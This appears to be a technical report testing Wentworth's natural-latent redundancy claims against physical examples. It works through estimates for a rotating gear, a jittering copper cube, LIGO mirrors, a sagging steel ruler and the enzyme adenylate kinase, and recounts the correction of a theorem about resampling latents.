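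The result also holds only in the limit, and it gives no estimate of how far apart two patches must be. Wentworth claims only "physics-level rigor" for the proofs. He expected them to contain subtle errors that a mathematician could repair, but still considered it "basically proven" that, in worlds with local laws, a small summary can hold what is relevant far away. One commenter objects that he assumes the summary F and never shows that a small one exists in a realistic system. The post contains no simulation of a gear. Wentworth estimated that the time to compute such summaries grows roughly as the cube of the number of variables, which was still too slow for the large models that interested him.

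The same commenter points out that the redrawn state comes from a probability distribution representing what some observer knows, not from a physical change to the metal, so different observers might end up with different surviving information. This seems a minor problem for the gear, because observers who do not know the individual atoms' velocities would have to hold very strange beliefs to disagree about the speed after seeing trillions of atoms. The problem is more serious for examples such as pencils, which Wentworth also uses, because each variable in those examples is already a pencil before the procedure starts.

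A later theorem about redrawing contained an error, and Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the theorem in its original form. Suppose either of two parts nearly determines a latent, and someone draws a new value for the latent using only one of the parts. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, from August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell claimed that the other part nearly determines the new value too, with an error at most nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample with a factor above ten, and then a family of counterexamples in which the factor grows without limit. The proof used an approximation that is valid only if two probabilities are close in ratio, but Wentworth and Lorell had ensured only that the two probabilities differed by a small amount. The same flaw invalidated their proof that looser natural latents imply stricter ones.

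In October 2025, Lorell proved a replacement for the first version in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. It measures the error between two distributions by comparing each with their average. Under this measure, each error of the redrawn latent is at most five times the sum of the original errors. The counterexamples to the first version put nearly all the probability on one outcome, whereas a gear might be turning at any of many speeds.

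### Patches of a hundred atoms

Wentworth's patches are a nanometre or so wide, with "a hundred-ish atoms each", and he writes that averaging the atoms' velocities in any one of them gives a reasonably precise estimate of the gear's rotation. One can check this with textbook physics. Along any one direction, the thermal velocity of an atom of mass m at temperature T has standard deviation √(kT/m), where k is Boltzmann's constant. For iron at 300 K,

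$$\sqrt{\frac{1.38\times10^{-23} \times 300}{9.27\times10^{-26}}} \approx 211 \text{ m/s}$$

A gear with a radius of 5 cm turning at 1,000 revolutions per minute has an angular speed of 105 radians per second, so its rim moves at 105 × 0.05 ≈ 5.2 m/s. The jitter of an atom at the rim is therefore about 40 times faster than the motion we want to infer from the atom.

The √n rule applies well here because, in classical physics, the atoms' thermal velocities at a single instant are independent. Neighbouring atoms push on each other, but these forces depend only on the atoms' positions. A snapshot of 100 atoms therefore gives the rim's speed with an error of 211/√100 ≈ 21 m/s, four times the speed itself, and the estimated direction of rotation would be wrong about 40% of the time. For 1% accuracy, the error has to be 0.052 m/s, which requires (211/0.052)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁷ atoms, or a cube of iron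 about 58 nm wide.

| Atoms in the patch | Width of the patch | Error in rim speed, one snapshot | Error as a share of 5.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 nm | 21 m/s | 400% |
| 10,000 | 5 nm | 2.1 m/s | 40% |
| 1.6 × 10⁷ | 58 nm | 0.05 m/s | 1% |
| 10¹¹ | 1 µm | 0.0007 m/s | 0.01% |

These are own estimates, and they assume perfect measurement of every atom's velocity.

A patch therefore needs about 10⁵ times as many atoms as Wentworth's figure, but the example still works with larger patches. If the gear is 1 cm thick, it contains about 4 × 10¹⁷ patches 58 nm wide. Patches near the axle move more slowly and give worse estimates, so a patch at a tenth of the radius has to be about 270 nm wide for the same accuracy. Slow gears need larger patches too. For a gear of the same size that turns once in 12 hours, like the hour hand of a clock, a cube about half a millimetre wide would be enough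 (own estimates).

The redrawing procedure works even with patches of a hundred atoms. It needs only weak redundancy, because the trillions of poor estimates from the other patches average out to an excellent one. Patches of this size are too small only for the stronger claim that any single patch is enough.

Watching a small patch for longer also helps, and the improvement is faster than the √n rule would give. An atom in a solid vibrates about a fixed place in the metal, so a forward thermal motion soon reverses. In iron at room temperature, the atom stays within roughly 0.01 nm of that place, while the rim carries the place along at 5.2 nm per nanosecond. Comparing the patch's position at two times therefore gives the distance travelled to within about 0.014 nm. This error is 1% of the distance once the patch has moved 1.4 nm, which takes about 0.3 nanoseconds (own estimate).

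Either way, the observer has to know how far the patch is from the axle, because a small gear turning fast and a large one turning slowly can produce the same velocity. The outer side of a patch moves faster than its inner side, so in principle the observer could also measure the rotation directly from that difference. Across 58 nm, however, the difference is only about 6 millionths of a metre per second, thousands of times smaller than the error in the average.

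The same snapshot gives far more information about where the gear is than about how fast it turns. If the rim could be moving in either direction, typically at 5.2 m/s, a hundred atoms give about 0.04 bits about its velocity, and even the 58 nm patch gives only about 6.6 bits. If the observer knows exactly where the hundred-atom patch belongs in the gear, an error of 0.01 nm in the patch's position corresponds to an error of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ radians in the gear's angle. When all angles are equally likely beforehand, measuring the angle this precisely gives about 33 bits (own estimates).

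## A copper cube at room temperature

Physicists have measured the jitter of copper's atoms and the stiffness of the metal many times, so copper is a good material for calculating how closely the parts of a real solid agree in pose. This example uses a copper cube 1 cm wide, at rest, at 300 K. According to *Atomic Properties*, a data sheet on copper, the crystal repeats every 3.6147 Å (1 ångström, Å, = 10⁻¹⁰ m) and has four atoms in each repeating unit. The cube therefore contains about 8.5 × 10²² atoms, each 2.56 Å from its nearest neighbours.

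The calculations assume that the observer knows the cube's geometry and each observed atom's assigned place in the lattice. The observer therefore cannot mistake one lattice site for another identical one, so only thermal motion can make pose estimates from different parts of the cube differ.

### How far an atom strays

A crystal scatters X-rays, neutrons or electrons into sharp beams, because its atoms are regularly spaced. Thermal motion blurs the pattern and weakens each beam by a factor exp(−Bs²), where s grows with the scattering angle. The constant B, the Debye–Waller factor, gives the size of the jitter:

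$$B = 8\pi^2 \langle u_x^2 \rangle$$

Here u_x is an atom's displacement from its usual place along one axis, and the angle brackets stand for an average.

Peng, Ren and colleagues (1996), in *Debye-Waller Factors and Absorptive Scattering Factors of Elemental Crystals*, calculated B for 44 elements from neutron measurements of their vibration frequencies, usually to within 2 or 3%. Their value for copper at 280 K is 0.5261 Å². The mean-square displacement is nearly proportional to temperature in this range, so at 300 K B is about 0.564 Å², and

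$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.564}{8\pi^2}} \approx 0.085 \text{ Å}$$

along each axis. An atom of copper thus typically strays by about 3% of the distance to its neighbour (own estimate).

Direct measurements support this figure. Hubert, Roemer and Beanland (2018), in *Structure refinement from 'Digital' Large Angle Convergent Beam Electron Diffraction Patterns*, fitted B to electron diffraction patterns of copper from 303 K to 753 K. Their results agree closely with many earlier X-ray and Mössbauer (gamma-ray) measurements. They chose copper as an easy case because its atoms are close to neutral spheres. For gallium arsenide, where chemical bonds distort the atoms, the same method gave values more than 30% above the best X-ray measurement.

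### Fitting a pose to jittering atoms

The three-point construction used for the ideal rigid body cannot take in more than three atoms. For jittering atoms the usual replacement is least squares, which chooses the rotation R and translation t that make the sum of squared misfits as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| x_i - R\,p_i - t \right|^2$$

As before, p is an atom's place in the geometry and x is its observed position. *Orientation Uncertainty Characteristics of Some Pose Measuring Systems* sets out a standard way to find the minimum, often called the Kabsch algorithm after Wolfgang Kabsch, who published a version in 1976:

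1. Find the centroid (the average position) of each set of points, and measure every point from the centroid of its own set. Call the results p̃ and x̃.
2. Form the 3 × 3 covariance matrix H = (1/n) Σ p̃ x̃ᵀ, which records how each coordinate in the geometry goes with each observed coordinate.
3. Factor it as H = U S Vᵀ, its singular value decomposition. U and V preserve lengths, and S has numbers only on its diagonal, none of them negative.
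4. Set R = V D Uᵀ, where D is the identity matrix, except that its last entry becomes −1 if V Uᵀ would be a reflection.
5. Set t to the observed centroid minus R times the centroid in the geometry.

The last step follows from a result Horn proves. Measuring both sets from their centroids makes the cross term between the translation and the other errors sum to zero, so the best translation moves one centroid exactly onto the other for any rotation.

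What remains is to choose R. Rotation preserves lengths, so expanding the squares leaves only one term that depends on R, and minimising the misfit means maximising Σ x̃ · R p̃. This sum is n times the trace of RH, the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. Substituting the factors of H gives

$$\operatorname{tr}(RH) = \operatorname{tr}(S\,Q), \qquad Q = V^{T} R\, U$$

Q preserves lengths, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The trace is therefore largest when every diagonal entry of Q is 1, which makes Q the identity and R = V Uᵀ. If V Uᵀ is a reflection, reversing the direction with the smallest entry in S gives the best rotation, because that reversal lowers the trace least.

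Horn writes the rotation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers, and finds it as an eigenvector of a 4 × 4 matrix, so he does not need this factorisation. Both methods minimise the same sum, so they give the same pose, and neither needs an initial guess.

A flat example with four atoms shows how jitter enters the fit. Let the atoms belong at the corners of a square 2 Å wide, at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The square has not moved, but jitter has carried the first atom 0.4 Å upwards, to (1, 1.4). The observed centroid is 0.1 Å too high. The covariance matrix is

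$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and for a turn by an angle θ, the trace of RH is 2.1 cos θ + 0.1 sin θ. This is largest when tan θ = 0.1/2.1, or θ ≈ 2.7°. One stray atom has therefore shifted the fitted pose by a quarter of its own displacement and turned it by almost three degrees. With more atoms in a wider patch, the same stray atom would do less harm.

### Errors when every atom jitters independently

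Suppose for now that the atoms jitter independently. By the √n rule, the centroid of n atoms has an error of σ/√n along each axis.

For orientation, distance from the axis of rotation matters as well. If the patch turns by a small angle θ about an axis through its centroid, an atom at distance ρ from the axis moves by θρ. When jitter moves that atom by d in the same direction, the atom taken alone suggests an angle of d/ρ. Least squares gives more weight to atoms far from the axis, and the fitted angle is Σρd / Σρ². Its error is

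$$\delta\theta = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum \rho^2}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}\;\rho_{rms}}$$

where ρ_rms is the root-mean-square distance of the atoms from the axis, a kind of effective radius. For a cubic patch of width ℓ, it is ℓ/√6, or about 0.41ℓ.

A patch 1 nm wide contains about 85 atoms. Its position error would be 0.085/√85 ≈ 0.009 Å, and its orientation error would be 0.009/4.1 ≈ 0.0022 radians, or about an eighth of a degree (own estimates). At fixed atomic density, n grows as ℓ³, so position error would fall as ℓ^(−3/2) and orientation error as ℓ^(−5/2).

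### The error at the far side of the cube

A small tilt matters little inside a tiny patch and a great deal a centimetre away. Medical imaging has the same difficulty, because doctors align scans by markers in one place and need accuracy in another. Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*, derived an approximate formula for the resulting error. *Fiducial detection and registration for 3D IMRT QA with organ‐specific dose information*, a paper on checking radiotherapy doses, uses it in this form:

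$$TRE^2 \approx \frac{FLE^2}{N}\left(1 + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{d_k^2}{f_k^2}\right)$$

FLE is the typical error in locating one of the N markers, counting all three directions, and TRE is the error at the target. The index k runs over three perpendicular axes through the markers' centroid. The target's distance from axis k is d_k, and the markers' root-mean-square distance from it is f_k. The 1 in the brackets comes from the error in the centroid, and the rest comes from the tilt.

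For atoms, FLE² = 3σ². For a cubic patch, each f_k² is ℓ²/6, and if the target is at distance L from the patch, the three d_k² add up to 2L². The formula then becomes

$$TRE^2 \approx \frac{3\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{4L^2}{\ell^2}\right)$$

With ℓ = 1 nm and L = 1 cm, the error at the target is 20 million times the error at the patch's centroid. Knowing the patch's position to 0.016 Å, combined over all three directions, would therefore predict the position of the cube's far side to only about 32 µm (own estimate).

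For three atoms at corners of the cube, each pair separated by the diagonal of a face, the formula gives an error of about 0.16 Å at the corner farthest from all three (own estimate). These three atoms give the cube's pose about two million times more accurately than 85 atoms in a nanometre patch, if the target is a centimetre away. Redundancy in a solid depends at least as much on how widely a part's atoms are spread as on how many atoms it contains.

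An observer cannot recognise a poor pose from how well the patch itself fits. For the misfit that remains after fitting, the radiotherapy paper quotes another approximation from Fitzpatrick and colleagues:

$$FRE^2 = \frac{N-2}{N}\,FLE^2$$

N markers have 3N coordinates and the fit adjusts six numbers to suit them, which gives the factor (3N − 6)/3N = (N − 2)/N. The factor does not depend on the width of the patch, so 85 atoms in a nanometre and 85 atoms spread over a centimetre leave the same misfit, although the second set gives a far better pose. Fitzpatrick and colleagues also found that accuracy is generally worst near the markers that line up most closely, and they warn against judging an alignment by its misfit.

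### Neighbours that move together

The displacements of the copper atoms are correlated, unlike the velocities of the gear's atoms. Each atom pushes on its neighbours, so when one is displaced to the left, the atoms around it tend to be too.

X-ray absorption can measure this because it depends on the distance between pairs of atoms. *Theoretical X-Ray Absorption Debye-Waller Factors* (Vila, Rehr and colleagues, 2008) compares calculations with such measurements for copper at 300 K. If nearest neighbours jittered independently, their mean-square relative displacement along the line between them would be 2σ², or about 0.0143 Å². The measured value is 0.0080 Å², which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the two atoms' displacements (own estimate). The experiments measure how the displacement changes with temperature, so the absolute value also relies on the paper's calculation.

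Sound waves explain the correlation and show how far it reaches. Any pattern of small displacements in a solid is a sum of waves, each with a wavenumber k, which is 2π divided by the wavelength. Heat keeps all of these waves in motion. Their contribution to an atom's displacement follows in three steps:

1. A long wave hardly deforms the metal, so it takes little energy for its size. At temperature T every wave has the same average energy, and its mean-square displacement is therefore k_BT/(Vμk²), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, V is the volume and μ is the shear modulus, the metal's resistance to sideways deformation.
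2. There are more short waves than long ones. The number with wavenumbers between k and k + dk is Vk² dk/(2π²) for each direction of vibration.
3. When these are multiplied, k² cancels. Equal ranges of k contribute equally, and all the waves up to k_max give

$$\langle u_x^2 \rangle \approx \frac{k_B T\, k_{max}}{2\pi^2 \mu}$$

The formula treats compression waves as no stiffer than shear waves, and ignores how strongly copper's stiffness depends on direction. Ledbetter and Naimon (1974), in *Elastic Properties of Metals and Alloys. II. Copper*, report that near absolute zero a copper crystal's resistance to shear is 82 GPa in one kind of direction and 26 GPa in another. The averaging rules they review give 44 to 60 GPa for a piece of many randomly oriented crystals. Copper softens a little as it warms, so 50 GPa is a reasonable round figure at room temperature.

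One can test the formula on a single atom. The atomic spacing sets the shortest possible wavelength, and matching the number of waves to the number of atoms gives k_max = 1.71 per Å. The formula then predicts a displacement of 0.085 Å, the same as the value from diffraction (own estimate). The agreement is partly luck, because the two simplifications shift the result in opposite directions, but it suggests that the formula is good enough for rough work.

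Adding up the same waves at two places a distance r apart gives the average product of the two displacements along any one axis:

$$\langle u_x(0)\,u_x(r) \rangle \approx \frac{k_B T}{4\pi \mu r}$$

Dividing by σ² turns this into a correlation, which one can compare with the measurements that Vila and colleagues list for the four nearest distances in copper (correlations are own estimates):

| Distance between the atoms | Measured mean-square relative displacement | Correlation implied by the measurement | Correlation from the formula |
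|---|---|---|---|
| 2.56 Å | 0.0080 Å² | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 3.61 Å | 0.0112 Å² | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 4.43 Å | 0.0097 Å² | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 5.11 Å | 0.0114 Å² | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The measured correlations do not fall smoothly, partly because a real crystal is stiffer in some directions than in others. But the formula still predicts roughly the right size for them, even though it treats the metal as a uniform elastic solid.

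A correlation that falls only as 1/r makes averaging less effective. The number of atoms at distance r from a given atom grows as r², so distant atoms together contribute more to the total correlation than nearby ones.

### Patches from a nanometre to a centimetre

The mean-square displacement of a whole patch is the average of the pair formula over all pairs of points in the patch. For a cube of width ℓ, the average of 1/r is 1.88/ℓ, which gives

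$$\langle u_x^2 \rangle_{patch} \approx \frac{1.88\,k_B T}{4\pi\mu\ell} \approx 0.15\,\frac{k_B T}{\mu \ell}$$

A quicker estimate keeps only the waves with k below 1/ℓ, which move the patch almost as a unit. It gives k_BT/(2π²μℓ), which has the same dependence on width but is smaller by a factor of three, so the predicted error is smaller by a factor of 1.7.

Position error therefore falls only as ℓ^(−1/2), while for independent atoms it would fall as ℓ^(−3/2). Weighting the atoms differently would not help much, because waves longer than the patch move all of its atoms together.

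Orientation error falls faster than position error as the patch gets wider. Waves about as long as the patch's width ℓ tilt the patch as well as shift it, and they move its opposite sides relative to each other by roughly as much as they move the whole patch. The tilt is therefore about the position error divided by ℓ, so it falls as ℓ^(−3/2). A fuller calculation for a ball of the same volume gives a tilt about 25% larger (own estimate).

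| Width of the patch | Atoms | Position error if atoms were independent | Position error with neighbours moving together | Orientation error | Resulting error 1 cm away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nm | 85 | 0.009 Å | 0.035 Å | 0.0035 rad | 50 µm |
| 1 µm | 8.5 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ Å | 0.0011 Å | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ rad | 1.6 nm |
| 1 cm | 8.5 × 10²² | 3 × 10⁻¹³ Å | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ Å | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ rad | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ m |

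The figures are this report's own estimates. Position errors are for one axis, and the last two columns allow for neighbours moving together. The bottom row applies to pieces about as large as the cube, such as its two halves.

The correlation makes the position error four times larger for the nanometre patch and almost 40 million times larger for the centimetre piece, where 8.5 × 10²² atoms that move together fix a position no better than about 60 million independent ones would. Even so, position estimates from the two halves of the cube differ by only about 10⁻¹⁵ m, roughly the size of a proton. A dent, a bend or a slight change of temperature would alter the cube's geometry and make the estimates differ by far more.

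If a coordinate is rounded to steps of width w and a patch gives it with a much smaller error s, the average uncertainty about the rounded value is about 2.6 s/w bits, which is that coordinate's contribution to the redundancy error. Suppose the pose consists of the position of one corner to the nearest millimetre and three angles to the nearest degree. A nanometre patch 1 cm from that corner then has a redundancy error of about 1.8 bits, nearly all of it from the angles, and a micrometre patch has one of about 0.00006 bits (own estimates).

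About a hundred atoms are nearly enough to determine the cube's pose at this precision, whereas a hundred were far too few to determine the gear's speed. Strong redundancy holds almost perfectly for a micrometre patch.

The same correlations limit mediation. Wentworth's argument about the gear left open how far apart two patches must be, but for copper we can estimate this, at least for the patches' positions. Once the pose is known, the positions of two nanometre patches a distance r apart, well inside the cube, have a correlation of about 0.53ℓ/r along each axis. At 10 nm, one patch's position gives about 0.006 bits about the other's. This information falls as 1/r², so it never reaches zero, but at 1 µm it is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ bits, which is negligible for practical purposes (own estimates).

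The result is less favourable for pieces in contact. The correlation depends only on the ratio of width to distance, so enlarging two adjoining cubes of metal does not make their jitter more independent. The atoms on either side of the boundary also push on each other directly, and a wider boundary has more of these atoms.

### The mirrors of LIGO

Gravitational-wave detectors are sensitive enough for this kind of jitter to matter. LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, measures tiny changes in the distances between heavy mirrors hanging several kilometres apart. As *Thermoelastic Noise and Homogeneous Thermal Noise in Finite Sized Gravitational-Wave Test Masses* explains, the laser beam measures the displacement of a mirror's face averaged over the beam spot, with more weight where the beam is brighter. This average over many atoms is a weighted version of the centroid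 in a least-squares fit, for one of the pose's six numbers.

The total jitter of this average follows from elasticity. If someone pressed on the mirror with a force spread out like the light in the beam, the face would yield like a spring of stiffness

$$K = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\,E\,w}{1-\nu^2}$$

Here w is the radius of the spot, the distance from its center at which the brightness falls to 1/e² of its peak. E is Young's modulus, which measures resistance to stretching, and ν is Poisson's ratio, which describes how much a stretched material narrows. Heat gives a spring of stiffness K a mean-square displacement of k_BT/K. For fused silica, the glass in LIGO's mirrors, E is about 72 GPa and ν about 0.17. A spot of radius 6 cm, close to the size in the current detectors, jitters by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ m (own estimate).

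This is close to the figure for the centimetre piece of copper, and it depends on size in the same way. K is proportional to w, so the jitter falls as w^(−1/2). Making the beam four times as wide halves the jitter, although the beam then averages over 16 times as many surface atoms. If the atoms moved independently, the jitter would fall to a quarter.

The gravitational waves that LIGO detects move its mirrors by much less than 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ m. LIGO can still detect them because most of the jitter is at the frequencies at which a mirror rings, thousands of hertz and above, and LIGO can measure slower changes. Friction inside the glass determines how much jitter remains at low frequencies. Without friction, each vibration would stay at its own frequency.

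Levin's 1998 paper *Internal thermal noise in the LIGO test masses* gives a direct way to calculate the slow part. Earlier calculations added up the mirror's separate modes of vibration. Levin instead imagines a pressure on the mirror's face, shaped like the beam and oscillating at the frequency of interest, and calculates how much energy friction would turn into heat. The fluctuation–dissipation theorem, a general result in statistical physics, then gives the thermal noise from that loss. Levin expected thermal noise of all kinds to dominate in the first LIGO detectors between 35 and 100 Hz.

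If the friction is uniform throughout the glass, the slow noise depends on spot size in the same way as the total jitter. In glass with a loss angle of 10⁻⁸, a vibration loses about that fraction of its energy in each radian of its cycle. The noise in a 1 Hz band at 100 Hz is then about 6 × 10⁻²¹ m, some 100,000 times smaller than the total jitter (own estimate).

Levin's method also shows when the match with the copper table fails. A force F over a spot of radius w produces a pressure proportional to F/w², and the energy in each cubic centimetre of strained material is proportional to the square of the pressure. What differs between the sources of noise is where the energy turns into heat (the scalings are own derivations):

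- Uniform friction acts on a volume of about w³, so the loss is proportional to w³ × (F/w²)², or F²/w. The noise falls as w^(−1/2).
- Friction in the mirror's thin reflective coating acts on a volume proportional to w², so the loss is proportional to F²/w². The noise falls as 1/w.
- Squeezing also warms the glass unevenly, and heat then flows from warmer to cooler places. The temperature gradient is proportional to F/w³, and the loss is its square times the volume, or F²/w³. The noise falls as w^(−3/2).

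Doubling the width of the spot therefore divides the noise by 1.4, 2 or 2.8, depending on the source. In the current detectors, the coating contributes more thermal noise than the glass beneath it, so widening the spot reduces their noise more than you would expect from the copper table. But the spot has to stay well inside the edge of the mirror, or too much light spills past it.

The precision of a pose depends on both the size of the part and how long the observer watches it. The copper cube's slowest vibrations are at about 100,000 Hz. If an observer averages the positions of the cube's two halves over a hundredth of a second, each vibration goes through a thousand cycles or more and largely cancels out. The estimates of the cube's position from the two halves then differ by much less than 10⁻¹⁵ m.

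## A bending ruler and a flexible protein

Averaging over more atoms or a longer time reduces jitter but does not correct for bending. When a solid bends, its parts actually turn by different amounts, and measuring each part more precisely only makes the differences clearer.

### A steel ruler clamped at one end

A steel ruler 300 mm long and 1 mm thick lies flat side up, with one end held level in a clamp and the rest hanging free. It sags under its own weight. For a thin beam of length L, thickness h, density ρ and stiffness E (Young's modulus), the textbook formulas for the free end are

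$$\text{drop} = \frac{3\rho g L^4}{2Eh^2}, \qquad \text{tilt} = \frac{2\rho g L^3}{Eh^2}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The width cancels, because a wider ruler is heavier and stiffer in the same proportion. With ρ = 7,850 kg/m³ and E = 200 GPa, the tip drops 4.7 mm and tilts 0.0208 radians, or about 1.2°. At a distance x from the clamp, the tilt is the tip's tilt times 1 − (1 − x/L)³, so most of the turning happens near the clamp (all figures for the ruler are own estimates).

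| Distance from the clamp | Drop | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 0 mm | 0° |
| 75 mm | 0.5 mm | 0.69° |
| 150 mm | 1.7 mm | 1.04° |
| 225 mm | 3.1 mm | 1.17° |
| 300 mm | 4.7 mm | 1.19° |

An observer who assumes the ruler is straight and sees only a patch at the tip will conclude that the whole ruler slopes by 1.19°. Extending that slope back to the clamp puts the clamped end 1.6 mm above its real position. An observer who makes the same assumption but sees only a patch beside the clamp will conclude that the ruler is level.

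Heat also bends the ruler slightly, and a thin strip flexes much more easily than a compact cube. If the ruler is 30 mm wide, it resists a bending torque at its free end like a spring of stiffness 1.7 newton-metres per radian. The tip's tilt jitters by about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ radians at room temperature, by the rule used for the LIGO mirrors. The tilt caused by the sag is 400 million times larger.

Using larger parts reduces the disagreement only a little. If the observer fits a straight ruler to each half, the half near the clamp gives a tilt of 0.66° and the outer half gives 1.16°. The two estimates differ by half a degree, although each half contains about 4 × 10²³ atoms.

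### Expansion

Steel lengthens by about 12 parts in a million for each degree of warming, so a 30 cm ruler that warms by 10 °C grows by 36 µm. If someone calculates the position of the ruler's centre from each end using the cold geometry, the two results will differ by 36 µm. The orientation is unaffected, because uniform expansion preserves angles.

Uneven warming does change the orientation. If one face of the ruler is hotter than the other, it expands more and the ruler curls. Full sunlight can make one face of a carbon steel ruler at most about 0.02 °C hotter than the other, which is enough to turn one end by 7 × 10⁻⁵ radians (0.004°) relative to the other end. This is too little to notice by eye but more than a million times the jitter.

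Warming the copper cube by a thousandth of a degree moves its opposite faces apart by 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ m, about 100,000 times the disagreement that jitter causes between its halves. When the cube stands on a table, its own weight shortens it by about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ m (own estimates).

### When the observer knows the shape

The bend doesn't matter if its shape is known. Subtracting 1.19° from the tilt of a patch at the tip, or 1.04° from the tilt of a patch at the midpoint, gives the same result, that the clamped end is level. The redundancy condition allows these different corrections because each part may have its own function for computing the latent, and a known bend only changes the geometry those functions use.

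An unknown bend is harder to deal with. Suppose a finger may be pressing on the ruler's midpoint, up or down, with a force of up to 0.5 N, the weight of a 50 g object. At full force it tilts the outer half by a further 0.64°. The metal beyond the finger carries none of the load, so the finger does not strain it. The outer half would look the same if someone had tilted and shifted the clamp instead, so even measuring every atom in it cannot reveal which happened. If all forces in that range are equally likely, measuring the outer half leaves about 3.7 bits of uncertainty about the clamped end's angle to the nearest tenth of a degree.

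One response is to add the bend to the latent, which then consists of the pose of the clamped end and the force of the finger. A patch in the outer half cannot determine this larger latent either. If the ruler is cut lengthwise into two strips 15 mm wide, each strip can determine it, because each runs from the clamp to the tip and includes the whole curve. However, small patches no longer qualify as parts. Each additional way the ruler can bend or twist adds another number that every part must determine.

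Uniform warming is easier to include because it increases the spacing between atoms by the same fraction in every patch. An observer can measure the spacing within a single patch, work out the expansion and correct the geometry. From a patch only a micrometre wide, the observer could determine the steel's temperature to roughly a hundredth of a degree (own estimate).

### Conventions for the pose of a changing shape

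Sometimes the observer wants one pose for a body whose shape keeps changing. Wilczek (2019), in *Three Easy Pieces (in tribute to Roman Jackiw)*, explains why this takes a convention. No rotation carries a straight ruler onto a bent one, so the question of how far the ruler has turned in between has no answer until someone decides how to line up the two shapes. Wilczek's method assigns every possible shape s a reference placement, and then describes the body as a rotation R of that placement:

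$$x = R\,s$$

Somebody else may place the reference shapes differently, turning each one by some rotation U(s). Their description of the same body is then

$$\tilde{R} = R\,U(s)^{-1}$$

A rigid body has only one shape, so U is a single fixed rotation, and the two descriptions differ like two compasses with different zero marks. For a body that deforms, U can change with the shape, so two people with different conventions can translate between their poses only if they know the shape. If the body returns to its original shape, the factors of U cancel and everyone agrees on how far it has turned.

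Several conventions are in common use.

**Best fit to all particles.** The observer fits the undeformed geometry to the deformed body by least squares. Chemists reached the same convention from another direction. In 1935 Carl Eckart looked for axes that would separate the rotation of a molecule from its vibration, and arrived at the condition

$$\sum_i m_i\,(R\,\tilde p_i) \times \tilde x_i = 0$$

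where m is an atom's mass and p̃ and x̃ are its reference and observed positions, measured from the centre of mass. *Eckart axis conditions and the minimization of the root-mean-square deviation* (2005) points out that the least-squares rotation satisfies this condition. The reason is short. The best rotation makes Σ m x̃ · R p̃ as large as possible, so an additional tiny turn ω cannot change the sum to first order. The change it would make is ω · Σ m (R p̃ × x̃), and this is zero for every ω only if Eckart's condition holds. The convention suits molecules that vibrate a little about one shape.

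The observer can fit the pose to a stiff core, a part that hardly deforms, and ignore the rest. *Exploring tidal dissipation in rubble pile binary secondaries* (2024) does this for a simulated asteroid made of loose rocks. The rocks near the surface shift, but pressure holds the deeper rocks nearly still, so a frame attached to a few of the deep rocks is convenient for mapping the surface.

The **principal axes** are the axes about which the body's mass is evenly balanced. The observer can calculate them from the present shape without any reference geometry, but they are unreliable for a body that is nearly round. In a plane, if the two moments of inertia differ by 1% and a deformation adds an off-diagonal term of 0.5%, the axes rotate by 22.5° (own calculation). *Librations of a body composed of a deformable mantle* (2021), which models rotating planets and moons, states that the principal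 axes stay close to a frame fixed in the body only when the deformations are small compared with the body's departure from roundness. In the asteroid simulations, the surface features sometimes swung back and forth relative to the principal axes, so a second frame was needed.

*Tidal Evolution and Spin-Orbit Dynamics* (2024) defines the **Tisserand frame** as the frame in which a deformable body's own angular momentum is zero. The internal motions may be large, but their contributions to the angular momentum cancel. The frame is convenient for planets and moons because the equations relating torque to rotation stay simple in it.

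For the sagging ruler, a frame attached to the clamped end has a tilt of 0°. The other three conventions all give about 0.95°, which is 80% of the tilt at the tip, provided the Tisserand frame started level when the ruler was straight. The choice of convention can therefore change the tilt by almost a degree, even for a ruler that most people would call rigid.

With larger deformations, the poses given by different conventions can differ by as much as the rotations of the parts do. Suppose two equal discs share an axle, and one turns by an angle φ while the other stays still. A fit to the first disc gives φ, a fit to the second gives 0, and a fit to both gives φ/2. When φ reaches 180°, every angle about the axle fits the pair equally badly, so there is no unique best fit.

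### Adenylate kinase

Proteins bend much further than rulers. The enzyme adenylate kinase moves a phosphate group between ATP and AMP, molecules that cells use to store and manage energy. In the bacterium *E. coli*, it is a chain of 214 amino acids (residues) folded into a large central domain, the CORE, and two smaller domains, the LID and the NMP domain, which close over the molecules the enzyme works on.

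Biologists can compare the two shapes in detail because they have crystal structures of the same chain in both. According to RCSB PDB's *4AKE*, the record of the open structure, earlier comparisons used enzymes from different species that shared only about a third of their residues, and gave rough descriptions of the motion. The open structure, published in 1996, has a resolution of 2.2 Å. Biologists can also use the order of the residues along the chain to match each atom in one structure to the same atom in the other.

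When the enzyme closes, the angle between the LID and the CORE falls from 95° to 60°, and the angle between the NMP domain and the CORE falls from 65° to 35°, according to *Realistic Transition Paths for Large Biomolecular Systems* (2025). The domains also move closer together. *Dynamic coupling between the LID and NMP domain motions* (2011) reports that the distance between the centres of the LID and the CORE shrinks from 29.5 Å to 20.5 Å, and the distance between those of the NMP domain and the CORE shrinks from 21.0 Å to 18.3 Å.

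An observer who sees only the LID and assumes the enzyme is open when it is closed will therefore misjudge the CORE's orientation by about 35°. Jitter would cause an error of only about 0.6° (own estimate). This figure comes from the formula for independent atoms, assuming the LID has 38 residues, each straying independently by 0.5 Å and lying about 8 Å from the axis of rotation.

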